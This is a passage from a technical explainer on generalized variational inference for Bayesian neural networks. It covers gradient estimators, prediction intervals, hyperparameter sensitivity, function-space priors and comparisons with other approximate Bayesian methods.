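Coherence remains important when data arrive in a stream or must be removed later. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) starts from coherence to derive a way of deleting the influence of particular observations from a posterior, and arrives at a KL divergence with an adjustable weight. With KL and no restriction on the distributions, deleting an observation means dividing out the factor $e^{-\ell}$ that it contributed. A GVI posterior with another divergence has no such factor, so removing an observation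 exactly requires refitting the posterior without it.

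## How is a network trained with it, from data to interval?

As in ordinary training, each step of GVI training takes a small batch of data, measures the loss and computes a gradient, and this repeats thousands of times. But each step adjusts the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of every weight instead of the weight itself. Let $\kappa$ be the list of all these means and standard deviations (1,502 numbers in the housing network), and let $q_\kappa$ be the distribution they describe. Training looks for the $\kappa$ that minimizes the GVI objective, which is the expected loss plus the divergence from the prior. A network's expected loss has no closed form, so each step estimates it from random draws of the weights from $q_\kappa$.

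### Black-box GVI step by step

Knoblauch and colleagues call their general algorithm black-box GVI, because it needs only a loss it can evaluate and a distribution it can sample from. They adapted an existing program for another model, the deep Gaussian process, in fewer than 100 lines of Python. One round of the algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw a minibatch $B$ of $K$ observations at random from the $n$ in the training data.
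2. Draw $S$ complete weight settings $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(S)}$ from $q_\kappa$.
3. Compute the loss of each setting on the minibatch and multiply it by $n/K$, so that on average it equals the loss on all the data.
4. Add the gradient of the divergence from the prior.
5. Reduce the random error in the gradient, if a method for doing so is available.
6. Move $\kappa$ a small step against the gradient, then start again.

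The factor $n/K$ is easy to forget. With 455 training observations and batches of 32, omitting it makes the divergence count 14 times too much, so the network's weights stay close to the prior and the credible intervals are too wide.

The gradient of the expected loss follows from the identity $\nabla q = q\,\nabla\log q$:

$$\nabla_\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\kappa}[\ell(w)] = \int \ell(w)\,\nabla_\kappa q_\kappa(w)\,dw = \mathbb{E}_{q_\kappa}\big[\ell(w)\,\nabla_\kappa \log q_\kappa(w)\big].$$

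Statisticians call $\nabla_\kappa\log q_\kappa$ the score, and an estimate based on this identity a score-function gradient. With the minibatch and the divergence included, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\frac{n}{K}\sum_{i\in B}\ell_i(w^{(s)})\Big]\nabla_\kappa\log q_\kappa(w^{(s)}) + \nabla_\kappa D(q_\kappa\,\|\,p),$$

and the update is $\kappa \leftarrow \kappa - \rho\,\hat g$ with learning rate $\rho$. The published pseudocode adds the step instead of subtracting it, which would increase the objective, so anyone who codes from it should reverse the sign.

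### The gradient of the divergence

The last term of $\hat g$ is exact if the divergence has a closed form. For a mean-field Gaussian $q$ and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s_0$, the Rényi divergence is a sum over weights of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\frac{s_0}{s_j} + \frac{1}{2\alpha(\alpha-1)}\log\frac{s_0^2}{v_j} + \frac{m_j^2}{2v_j}, \qquad v_j = \alpha s_0^2 + (1-\alpha)s_j^2.$$

This formula requires $v_j$ to be positive, which is always true for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For larger $\alpha$, this requirement limits how wide the posterior can be. At $\alpha = 2$, for instance, the posterior variance of a weight must stay below twice its prior variance, or the divergence is infinite. Knoblauch and colleagues recommend a prior wide enough to prevent this.

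With other priors, the KL divergence may have no closed form. Blundell and colleagues, for example, used a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which allows a few large weights while keeping most of them small. The divergence is still an expectation, $D = \mathbb{E}_q[d(w)]$ with $d = \log q - \log p$, so averaging $d\,\nabla\log q + \nabla d$ over the sampled weights gives an unbiased gradient, meaning one that is correct on average.

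The Rényi divergence is a logarithm of an expectation, $D = \tau(\mathbb{E}_q[d(w)])$ with $d = (p/q)^{1-\alpha}$ and $\tau(u) = \log u/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\tau'\big(\mathbb{E}_q[d]\big)\cdot\mathbb{E}_q\big[d\,\nabla_\kappa\log q_\kappa + \nabla_\kappa d\big].$$

Here $\tau'(u)$ is proportional to $1/u$, and the reciprocal of a sample average is not, on average, the reciprocal of the true value. The estimate is therefore biased, but the bias shrinks as $S$ grows. The published formula for this case has $\tau$ where the chain rule gives $\tau'$, and it omits the term $d\,\nabla\log q$. These errors do not affect the paper's experiments, because Knoblauch and colleagues used closed-form divergences throughout.

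### Why most implementations use another gradient

The score-function gradient is very noisy. In the one-weight example, there are ten observations that all equal 0, and the noise variance is 1. If $q$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 partway through training, the true derivative of the expected loss with respect to the mean is 10. The table shows how much single-draw estimates typically differ from this value.

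| Estimator | Standard deviation of a one-draw estimate | Draws for the accuracy of one reparameterized draw |
|---|---|---|
| Score function | 53.8 | 322 |
| Score function with control variate | 14.6 | 24 |
| Reparameterization | 3.0 | 1 |

Much of the noise in the first row comes from the constant in the Gaussian log-likelihood, about 9.2 for ten observations. The constant doesn't affect which $q$ is best, but the estimator multiplies it by the random score. A control variate, which is a random quantity with a known mean, removes this noise. Here it is the score itself, whose mean is zero, so subtracting a multiple of it leaves the average unchanged. The best multiple is the covariance between gradient and score divided by the variance of the score, which the computer can estimate from the draws.

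Knoblauch and colleagues also describe Rao-Blackwellization, which computes each weight's gradient using only the loss terms that depend on that weight. In a fully connected network with one output, every loss term depends on every weight, so this leaves the gradient unchanged.

Reparameterization is the method behind Bayes by Backprop, the training algorithm of Blundell and colleagues. It writes each weight as

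$$w_j = m_j + s_j\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The random part $\varepsilon_j$ no longer depends on $\kappa$, so the gradient can move inside the expectation:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_j}\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}\Big], \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial s_j}\mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j}\Big].$$

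Backpropagation, the usual way of computing a network's gradients, computes $\partial\ell/\partial w_j$ for all weights in one pass. Reparameterization uses these derivatives, so it has a separate slope for each weight. The score-function estimate uses only the total loss, which does not show which of the 751 random deviations raised it. To keep $s_j$ positive, programs usually train $\log s_j$, or a number $\rho_j$ with $s_j = \log(1+e^{\rho_j})$.

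The reparameterization trick requires a loss that is differentiable in the weights and a distribution that can be written as a transformation of noise from a fixed distribution. The log-likelihood and the robust beta and gamma losses are differentiable in the weights, and a Gaussian can be written as such a transformation, so GVI can use the trick unchanged. The score-function estimator remains useful for discrete weights.

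Some gradient noise remains because all observations in a minibatch usually share the same weight draw. Local reparameterization reduces this noise by sampling the input to each unit separately for every observation. *Rao-Blackwellised Reparameterisation Gradients* (2025) compares the gradient variance of plain and local reparameterization with that of a new estimator on image-classification networks.

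### From trained network to 90% interval

After training, a prediction interval for a new input $x_*$ takes four steps:

1. Draw $M$ weight settings from $q$.
2. Run the network once with each setting, which gives outputs $f_1,\dots,f_M$.
3. Add an independent noise draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ to each output.
4. Sort the results and take the 5% and 95% quantiles.

If training used standardized outcomes, the endpoints then have to be converted back to the original units.

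In the earlier example, with an output spread of 0.3 and noise of 0.4, the 90% interval is $2.0 \pm 0.82$, or 1.18 to 2.82. Skipping the third step and leaving out the noise gives $2.0 \pm 0.49$, which contains 68% of new observations. The error grows as more data shrink the output spread. At a spread of 0.15, the interval without noise contains 44% of new observations.

The number of draws matters too. Knoblauch and colleagues used $M = 100$ for their test predictions. With 100 draws, the interval from the 5th to the 95th sorted value contains 89% of the predictive distribution on average, but this share varies from one run to the next with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 1,000 draws the variation falls to about 1 point. Under Gaussian noise there is a cheaper way to reduce it, which is to skip the noise draws and solve

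$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^M \Phi\Big(\frac{y - f_m}{\sigma}\Big) = 0.05$$

for the lower endpoint, and the same equation with 0.95 for the upper one, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Only the randomness of the weight draws then remains.

### The choices that set the width

The user has to make several choices before training, and most of them affect the width of the intervals.

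| Choice | Usual starting point | Effect on intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Prior scale $s_0$ | 1 for every weight | A larger value usually widens intervals where data are sparse |
| Rényi $\alpha$ | 1, which is standard VI | Lower values widen the credible interval, higher values narrow it |
| Robust loss $\beta$ or $\gamma$ | 1.01 to 1.1 | Higher values discount outliers, which lowers a learned noise variance and narrows prediction intervals |
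| Starting values of $s_j$ | well below $s_0$ | Intervals stay too narrow if training stops early |
| Weight draws per update | one or a few | No effect on the target if the gradient is unbiased, but fewer draws mean noisier training |
| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | learned | Sets a minimum width for prediction intervals |

Noise often accounts for most of a predictive interval's width, so how the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is handled can matter more than the choice of divergence. Fixing $\sigma^2$ makes sense if the measurement error is known, but a wrong value makes every interval wrong.

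Knoblauch and colleagues learn it by minimizing the GVI objective over $\sigma^2$ along with $\kappa$. With the usual Gaussian loss, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(y_i - \bar f(x_i)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_q\big(f_w(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. The learned noise thus already contains the output spread at the training inputs, and the prediction step adds the spread a second time. If the training errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the output spread is 0.3, then $\hat\sigma^2$ is 0.25 instead of 0.16, and the 90% interval is $\pm 0.96$ instead of $\pm 0.82$. Overfitting has the opposite effect, because training errors are then smaller than errors on new data. In DVI, learning $\sigma^2$ in a similar way can make it collapse to very small values.

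A third option is to infer $\sigma^2$, giving it a prior and an approximate posterior. The interval then also reflects uncertainty about the noise level, which matters mainly for small data sets. Knoblauch and colleagues say this is easy in GVI, but they optimized $\sigma^2$ to keep the comparison with DVI fair. Finally, a second network output can predict the variance for each input. This lets intervals widen where the data are noisier, but the network can also compensate for a poor fit by predicting a high variance.

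**Starting variances.** Training usually starts with very small $s_j$, because large random weights make early learning erratic. Unlu and Aitchison (2021) show in *Gradient Regularization as Approximate Variational Inference* how this can leave the posterior too narrow. The Adam optimizer moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001, this allows a movement of about 4 over 100 epochs (passes through the data). They started $\log s_j$ 3 below its prior value, so a weight that the data do not constrain would need most of that movement to return to the prior.

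In one set of tests, standard VI had not converged after 100 epochs. A network stopped at that point behaves like an ordinary network with a little noise on its weights, and the width of its prediction intervals would come almost entirely from $\sigma^2$. Raising the learning rate tenfold for the $\log s_j$ alone largely solved the problem. This change improved the ELBO but lowered test accuracy, so a user who selects settings by accuracy is likely to choose the unconverged version.

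**Tuning on the training objective.** It may seem natural to choose $\alpha$ the same way as $\sigma^2$, by whichever value gives the lowest objective. The one-weight example with sample mean 0 shows why this fails (the objective leaves out a constant):

| $\alpha$ | Lowest value of the objective | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.54 | ±0.75 |
| 1 | 1.20 | ±0.59 |
| 2 | 0.83 | ±0.43 |
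| 10 | 0.27 | ±0.20 |

A higher $\alpha$ penalizes a narrow posterior less, so optimizing the objective always selects the largest $\alpha$ available, and the interval shrinks towards a point. The noise variance does not have this problem, because the $\log\sigma$ term in the Gaussian log-likelihood penalizes a $\sigma$ that is too large, and the squared errors penalize one that is too small.

Robust losses instead fail because each value of $\beta$ puts the loss on a different scale. For a perfect prediction with noise variance 1, the beta loss is −8.3 at $\beta = 1.1$ and −98.1 at $\beta = 1.01$, so the user cannot judge fit by comparing these values. The user has to choose both kinds of parameter on data not used in training.

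Such a check is more reliable than intuition. When Knoblauch and colleagues combined robust losses with different divergences, the Rényi divergence improved the NLL on the Boston housing and concrete data but worsened it on the yacht data. They concluded that GVI needs a good strategy for selecting these parameters.

The effect of each choice also depends on the others. In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) trained BNNs under many combinations of settings on two synthetic data sets, using standard VI and a form of DVI. They scored each network by RMSE and by the interval score, which for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the observation falls outside. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much each setting affects these scores, alone and in combination. Many settings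 interacted in their effects on both scores, so tuning them one at a time can miss good combinations. They advise against relying on default values and suggest an automated search instead.

### What it costs

A mean-field BNN has twice as many parameters as an ordinary network but need not take much longer to train. On the CIFAR-10 image set, Unlu and Aitchison measured 43.2 seconds per epoch for standard VI and 41.8 for an ordinary network of the same design. GVI with a closed-form divergence should take about as long as VI, since it only replaces one sum over the weights with another. However, each extra weight draw per update adds another forward and backward pass, so ten draws require nearly ten times as much computation as one.

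Unlu and Aitchison's method avoids sampling weights in training by approximating the expected loss with a penalty on squared gradients. It took 114.9 seconds per epoch, and it cannot use the common ReLU activation function because ReLU has no usable second derivative. However, its best settings gave lower calibration errors than those of sampled VI on all four image data sets.

A predictive interval from 100 weight draws needs 100 runs of the network, while an ordinary prediction needs one. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bernhard Klein, 2025) replaces these runs with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through each layer, treating every intermediate value as Gaussian. This was several orders of magnitude faster than sampling on embedded ARM processors. However, the result is only a mean and a variance, so an interval built from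 them will miss any skew in the true predictive distribution.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the number of parameters by writing each $m \times n$ weight matrix as a product $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $n \times r$, with $r$ small. They learn distributions over the entries of $A$ and $B$, so the number of means and standard deviations falls from $2mn$ to $2r(m+n)$. For a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix and $r = 10$, it falls from 2 million to 40,000.

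The entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent, but weights in the same row or column of $W$ share some of them, so those weights are correlated, which a mean-field family does not allow. In tests on tabular, text, time-series and image data, the method was often better calibrated than mean-field VI. It used up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five ordinary networks, though the ensemble could still have a better likelihood on data similar to the training set. Toure and Stephens trained with a weighted KL divergence, but the factorization does not require it. GVI could use a Rényi divergence for $A$ and $B$ instead, which has a closed form if their priors are Gaussian.

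## What changes when the prior is placed on the network's function instead of its weights?

GVI's divergence term usually measures departure from a prior on the weights, but few people have beliefs about weights. In the housing network with standardized inputs and tanh activations, the default $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ prior on every weight gives the output a standard deviation of 6.4 at a typical input, while standardized house prices have a standard deviation of 1. The output's standard deviation rises to 9.0 with 100 hidden units instead of 50, and to 18.7 with 50 ReLU units. Changing only the architecture therefore also changes the prior belief about house prices.

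People more often know something about the function, for example that it is smooth or that it repeats every year. A Gaussian process (GP) can express such knowledge. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice for a single input is

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2a^2}\Big),$$

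where $\sigma_f$ sets the typical size of the function and the length scale $a$ sets how fast it varies. Function values one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and values three length scales apart have a correlation of 0.01. Other kernels produce rough or periodic functions.

One way to use a GP is to fit a weight prior to it. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) describes how to tune the weight prior until the network's functions resemble samples from a chosen GP, and *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adds learned activation functions. Weight-space training then works as before, but the prior only approximates the GP. Using the GP itself as the prior raises a mathematical problem.

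### Why the KL divergence is infinite

Let $P$ be the GP prior, and let $Q$ be the distribution over functions given by weights drawn from $q$. The natural objective is the expected loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that, for networks with the usual activation functions, this KL divergence is infinite for every $q$ if the GP is non-degenerate, meaning that its values at arbitrarily many inputs can vary freely.

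The KL divergence from a network's distribution over functions, $Q$, to a non-degenerate GP prior, $P$, is infinite because $Q$ puts all its probability on a set of functions that has probability zero under $P$. For example, the network $f(x) = wx$ has one weight, and its outputs at $x=1$ and $x=-1$ always sum to zero. Under $P$, the two values sum to exactly zero with probability zero. In general, the outputs of a network with $k$ weights at $k+1$ inputs lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, and the GP gives that surface probability zero. The objective is therefore infinite for every distribution $q$ over the weights, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

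Choosing a different $\alpha$ does not help. Burt and colleagues extended the result to all f-divergences, including KL, total variation and the alpha-divergences. For distributions with no overlap, each of these takes its largest possible value whatever $q$ is. The Rényi alpha-divergence is a function of the alpha-divergence, so it is infinite too. The problem also arises with network priors. Along a line through the input space, a network with one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units has $k+1$ straight pieces, so a 50-unit prior and a 100-unit posterior never produce the same function.

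The KL divergence is finite if the prior and posterior use the same architecture, because the divergence between functions can't exceed the divergence between weights. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this, but its prior is still on the weights. Sun, Zhang, Shi and Grosse had earlier kept the GP prior and compared the two distributions only at a finite random set of inputs, where the divergence can be finite. The full KL divergence is the supremum over all finite sets of inputs, so their version understates it. Burt and colleagues tested this approach on Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior, and every finite-set variant overfitted to some extent.

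### Gaussian Wasserstein inference

Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, showed that Bayes' rule still minimizes expected loss plus KL divergence when the prior is a distribution over functions. This let them replace KL with another divergence, as GVI allows, and they chose the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two normal distributions on the line with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, its square is $(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2$. The distance doesn't require the distributions to overlap. For example, the squared distance between $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and a point mass at 0 is 1, while the KL divergence between them is infinite.

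Both $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussian measures, the distributions over functions that GPs define. Each has a mean function $m$ and a covariance operator $C$, which plays the role of a covariance matrix. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i))\Big] + \|m_Q-m_P\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,C_Q + \mathrm{tr}\,C_P - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(C_P^{1/2}C_QC_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

The expected loss has a closed form under Gaussian noise. Averages over the training inputs estimate the norm and the first two traces. For the last trace, Wild and colleagues compute the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix on a subsample of $n_S$ inputs, typically about 100. With batches of size $B$, each step takes on the order of $n_S^2B + n_S^3$ operations, plus those needed to evaluate the mean functions and the kernels.

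Their main method, GWI-net, uses an ordinary neural network as the mean $m_Q$. The covariance comes from a sparse GP, which summarizes the data through a small set of inputs $Z$ called inducing points:

$$r(x,x') = k(x,x') - k_Z(x)^\top k(Z,Z)^{-1}k_Z(x') + k_Z(x)^\top\Sigma\,k_Z(x').$$

The first two terms are the prior covariance that would remain if the function's values at $Z$ were known. The last term adds the uncertainty about those values, through a matrix $\Sigma$ that training adjusts. A 95% prediction interval is $m_Q(x)\pm1.96\sqrt{r(x,x)+\sigma^2}$, and computing it takes one run of the network instead of 100.

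The earlier one-weight example, with ten observations equal to 0, shows how this distance affects the width of an interval.

| Divergence from the prior | 95% credible interval for the output |
|---|---|
| KL (standard Bayes) | ±0.59 |
| Squared Wasserstein | ±0.33 |
| Squared Wasserstein, all quantities in units a tenth as large | ±1.87 after converting back |

The ±0.33 interval contains only 72% of the exact posterior's probability. The Wasserstein penalty for narrowing the interval never exceeds 1 in this example, so it has the same weakness as the bounded alpha-divergence. With 100 observations, the Wasserstein interval is five times narrower than the Bayesian one. The result also depends on the units. Recording prices in units a tenth as large multiplies the squared distance by 100 but changes the expected loss only by a constant, so the prior has far more influence.

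Wild and colleagues standardize the outcomes, which fixes the units but doesn't show that the intervals have the right width. Training can shrink only the $\Sigma$ term of the sparse GP covariance, which limits how much the intervals can narrow. The other two terms keep them wide far from the inducing points.

### The regularized KL divergence

Cinquin and Bamler (2025), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, keep the KL formula and add a small positive number $\gamma$ to both covariance operators, so that the two distributions overlap. They call the method generalized function-space VI (GFSVI).

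They also keep a normal distribution over the weights, with mean $m$ and diagonal covariance $S$. To turn it into a Gaussian measure, they replace the network by its linear approximation around the mean weights:

$$f_L(x;w) = f(x;m) + J(x)(w-m),$$

where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output at $x$ is then normal with mean $f(x;m)$ and variance $J(x)SJ(x)^\top$.

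Each training step draws $M$ measurement points $\mathbf{x}$ at random from the input space and estimates the divergence by the ordinary KL formula for two normal distributions:

$$\tfrac12\,d^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}d + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q - I\big) - \tfrac12\log\det\big(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q\big).$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two means at the measurement points, and the covariance matrices are $\Sigma_P = k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x})+\gamma MI$ and $\Sigma_Q = J(\mathbf{x})SJ(\mathbf{x})^\top+\gamma MI$. The estimate converges to the true regularized divergence with an error of order $1/\sqrt M$.

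The network $f(x)=wx$ shows why this works. Let $w$ have mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and let the prior make the outputs at 1 and −1 independent standard normals. For small $\gamma$, the divergence at these two points is approximately

$$s^2 - 1 - \tfrac12\log(2s^2) - \tfrac12\log(\gamma M).$$

The last term becomes infinite as $\gamma$ goes to zero, but it is the same for every $s$. The remaining terms have a clear minimum at $s^2 = 0.5$, where the network's output varies as much as the prior allows in the one direction it can move. Cinquin and Bamler used $\gamma = 10^{-10}$ in most experiments. Larger values weaken the prior's influence, and values that are too small cause numerical errors.

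Under Gaussian noise, a step with batch size $B$ takes on the order of $B+M^3$ operations, and evaluating the linearized network requires about three times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. On the Boston housing data with $M=100$, training took 44 seconds, compared with 38 for mean-field VI.

### What the experiments measured

Both groups tested their methods on images and on regression data from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. Neither measured the coverage of prediction intervals.

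| | Gaussian Wasserstein inference (GWI-net) | Regularized KL (GFSVI) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression data | 9 data sets, ten random 90/10 splits | 11 data sets, five-fold cross-validation |
| Regression scores | NLL | Log-likelihood, mean squared error |
| Mean rank on likelihood (1 is best) | 2.06 among 8 methods | 1.55 among 6 methods |
| Runner-up | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| Mean-field VI | 7.00 | 3.45 |
| Image data | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST |
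| Calibration measure | None | Calibration error on images only |

The competing methods included other weight-space methods, such as dropout in the GWI-net study and the Laplace approximation in the GFSVI study, and several function-space methods. Wild and colleagues took the competing methods' regression results from an earlier paper by Ma and Hernández-Lobato.

GWI-net's good NLL is weak evidence that its intervals are well calibrated. When Wild and colleagues replaced the neural network mean with a GP mean but kept the same objective and form of covariance, the mean rank was only 5.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better point predictions. Wild and colleagues also shrank the predictive variance by a factor chosen to give the best NLL on validation data, so the scores partly reflect a correction made after training.

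On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, GWI-net had the best accuracy, 93.3%. It also had the best accuracy and negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, but its uncertainty was poor at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary network scored 0.81.

GFSVI's published error and likelihood allow a rough check of its interval widths, if the reported score is the log density of the predictive distribution. The benchmark is a normal forecast with a constant variance equal to the mean squared test error. On the Denmark road data (434,874 rows), GFSVI's mean squared error of 0.155 implies a benchmark negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.487, and GFSVI scored 0.487. On the Boston data (506 rows), the benchmark is 0.371 and GFSVI scored 0.733. A constant width about 40% too small would explain the gap, and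 so would one a little more than twice the right size. The widths look about right on average for the large data set and doubtful for the small one.

Cinquin and Bamler also modeled ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements, using a kernel based on fluid physics. GFSVI's log-likelihood was −6.6, against −22.7 for a function-space method with a weight prior and −0.5 for an exact GP. GFSVI's squared error was only 1.6 times the exact GP's, so most of the gap in likelihood between them must come from the predictive widths. GFSVI's intervals were probably too narrow, because likelihood falls faster when intervals are too narrow than when they are too wide.

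The direct measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups classifications by predicted confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error was 0.002 for GFSVI and 0.021 for mean-field VI. On Fashion-MNIST, mean-field VI did better, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.020 for GFSVI. These errors measure the calibration of class probabilities, not the coverage of regression intervals.

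### What the change costs

GWI-net's intervals come from a GP placed around a network's predictions. It has no distribution over weights, so it is not a BNN in the usual sense. Because the variance comes from the GP and the mean from the network, the two can be inconsistent. When Cinquin and Bamler gave GWI-net a periodic kernel, the variance repeated with the period but the mean did not, so its intervals can be narrow far from the data where its predictions are wrong. GFSVI did not have this problem in the same test, because its mean and variance come from the same network.

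GFSVI keeps the weight distribution, but the network must be able to imitate the kernel. In one-dimensional tests, small ReLU networks underfitted with a smooth kernel, and their uncertainty collapsed with a rough one. Small tanh networks worked with most standard kernels. Ten measurement points were enough for a smooth kernel, but a rough one needed more.

For images, the results depended considerably on the choice of measurement points, the inputs at which the method compares functions. When Cinquin and Bamler replaced partly random images with pictures of Japanese characters, GFSVI's accuracy at telling clothing images from digits rose from 85% to almost 100%, but its calibration error on the clothing images rose from 0.020 to 0.042. The prior constrains the network only at the measurement points, so they are effectively part of the prior.

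The benchmarks also made little use of the main advantage of function priors, which is that a person can use them to state what they believe. Both groups fitted the kernel's parameters to training data, and Cinquin and Bamler chose the type of kernel by validation score. The exception is the ocean experiment, where the exact GP did better than the network.

A GVI objective is also generally not a lower bound on the evidence, so it can't be used in place of the evidence to compare priors. *Functional Wasserstein Bridge Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wu, Xuan and Lu, 2024) proposes a different function-space objective that is well defined and is still a lower bound on the evidence.

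One can also keep a weight prior and penalize the function separately. Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, predict ship movements with a network that gives the rate of change of a ship's state. They add the GP's negative log density, typically evaluated at 20 to 50 fixed points, to the usual weight-space objective. They cite GVI as the justification, but show that the result equals standard VI with a modified weight prior, so the KL divergence stays finite. On ship data from New York Harbor, they report better accuracy and calibration than a network with only a weight prior.

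## How does it compare with other approximate Bayesian methods?

Like GVI, other approximate Bayesian methods predict by running the network with a set of weight settings and adding the noise, but they get those settings in different ways. Sampling methods target the exact posterior, while GVI is designed to target a different distribution.

### Where each method gets its weights

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** treats a weight setting as a particle sliding over a landscape of height $U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) - \log p(w)$, so probable weights lie in the valleys. The computer gives the particle a random momentum and simulates its motion in small steps. It accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the simulation's accumulated error in total energy, and otherwise returns the particle to its starting point. Over many repetitions, the distribution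 of the particle's positions approaches the exact posterior. Klein contrasts this asymptotic exactness with VI, which gives up exactness for speed. Sejdinovic (2024), in *Generalised Variational Inference Meets Bayesian Deep Learning*, explains why such samplers often do not scale to deep networks. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) points out that they also lack a straightforward way to compare models.

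**Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling** is ordinary training with noise added to every step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla \hat U(w) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla\hat U$ is the gradient estimated from a minibatch. After an initial period, the weights that the algorithm visits are approximate posterior samples. The usual version has no acceptance test to correct errors, so the result depends on $\eta$. In the one-weight example with ten observations of 0, the exact posterior variance is 0.091, but a step size of 0.02 gives a variance of 0.102 even with exact gradients.

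**The Laplace approximation** starts from a single trained network, whose weights sit at a peak of the posterior, and places a normal distribution there with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of $U$. The talk *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* notes that Laplace and VI can share the same Gaussian family but choose its parameters differently. Laplace uses only the curvature at the peak, while VI averages over the region that $q$ covers. For a posterior density proportional to $e^{-w^4/4}$, which is flat at its peak, Laplace gives an infinite variance and VI gives 0.58, compared with a true variance of 0.68. The full curvature matrix has 282,376 distinct entries for the housing network's 751 weights, and it grows quickly with network size, so larger networks require a simplified matrix.

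**Monte Carlo dropout** randomly deletes connections in a network during training and keeps doing so at prediction time. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how each random pattern of deletions gives a different output. The spread of these outputs is the uncertainty estimate. One can view the patterns as draws from a variational posterior in which each weight is either zero or a learned value. However, the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. If ten observations average 2, a one-weight network trained with a 10% dropout rate and no weight penalty learns the value 2. Its output is 2 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard deviation would be the same with ten million observations averaging 2.

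**A deep ensemble** is a set of several ordinary networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Because the loss has many local minima, the networks end up in different ones, and the predictive distribution averages their predictions. The method needs no prior or divergence, but it multiplies the compute needed for training by the number of networks. Prediction takes little compute, since five networks need five runs, whereas Knoblauch and colleagues used 100 weight draws for GVI.

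**Divergence VI (DVI)** differs from standard VI only in how it measures the distance to the exact posterior, and it also predicts with draws from $q$. In the thin-ellipse example, where both true variances are 1, the best mean-field variances are 0.19 under KL, 0.44 under the Rényi divergence at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 1 as $\alpha$ tends to 0. The last value is right for each weight separately, but the approximation leaves out their correlation, so the output $w_1 - w_2$ has a variance of 2 instead of the true 0.2. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, combined DVI with dropout to counter VI's tendency to underestimate uncertainty.

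The one-weight example shows how far the methods can disagree on a problem with a known answer.

| Method | 95% credible interval for the output | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | ±0.59 | samples the exact posterior |
| Langevin sampling, $\eta = 0.02$ | ±0.63 | step-size error |
| Laplace | ±0.59 | the posterior is normal |
| DVI, any $\alpha$ | ±0.59 | the family contains the exact posterior |
| GVI, $\alpha = 0.5$ | ±0.75 | different target |
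| GVI, $\alpha = 2$ | ±0.43 | different target |
| Monte Carlo dropout | ±0 | the learned weight is 0, so deleting it changes nothing |
| Deep ensemble | ±0 | the loss has one minimum, and every network reaches it |

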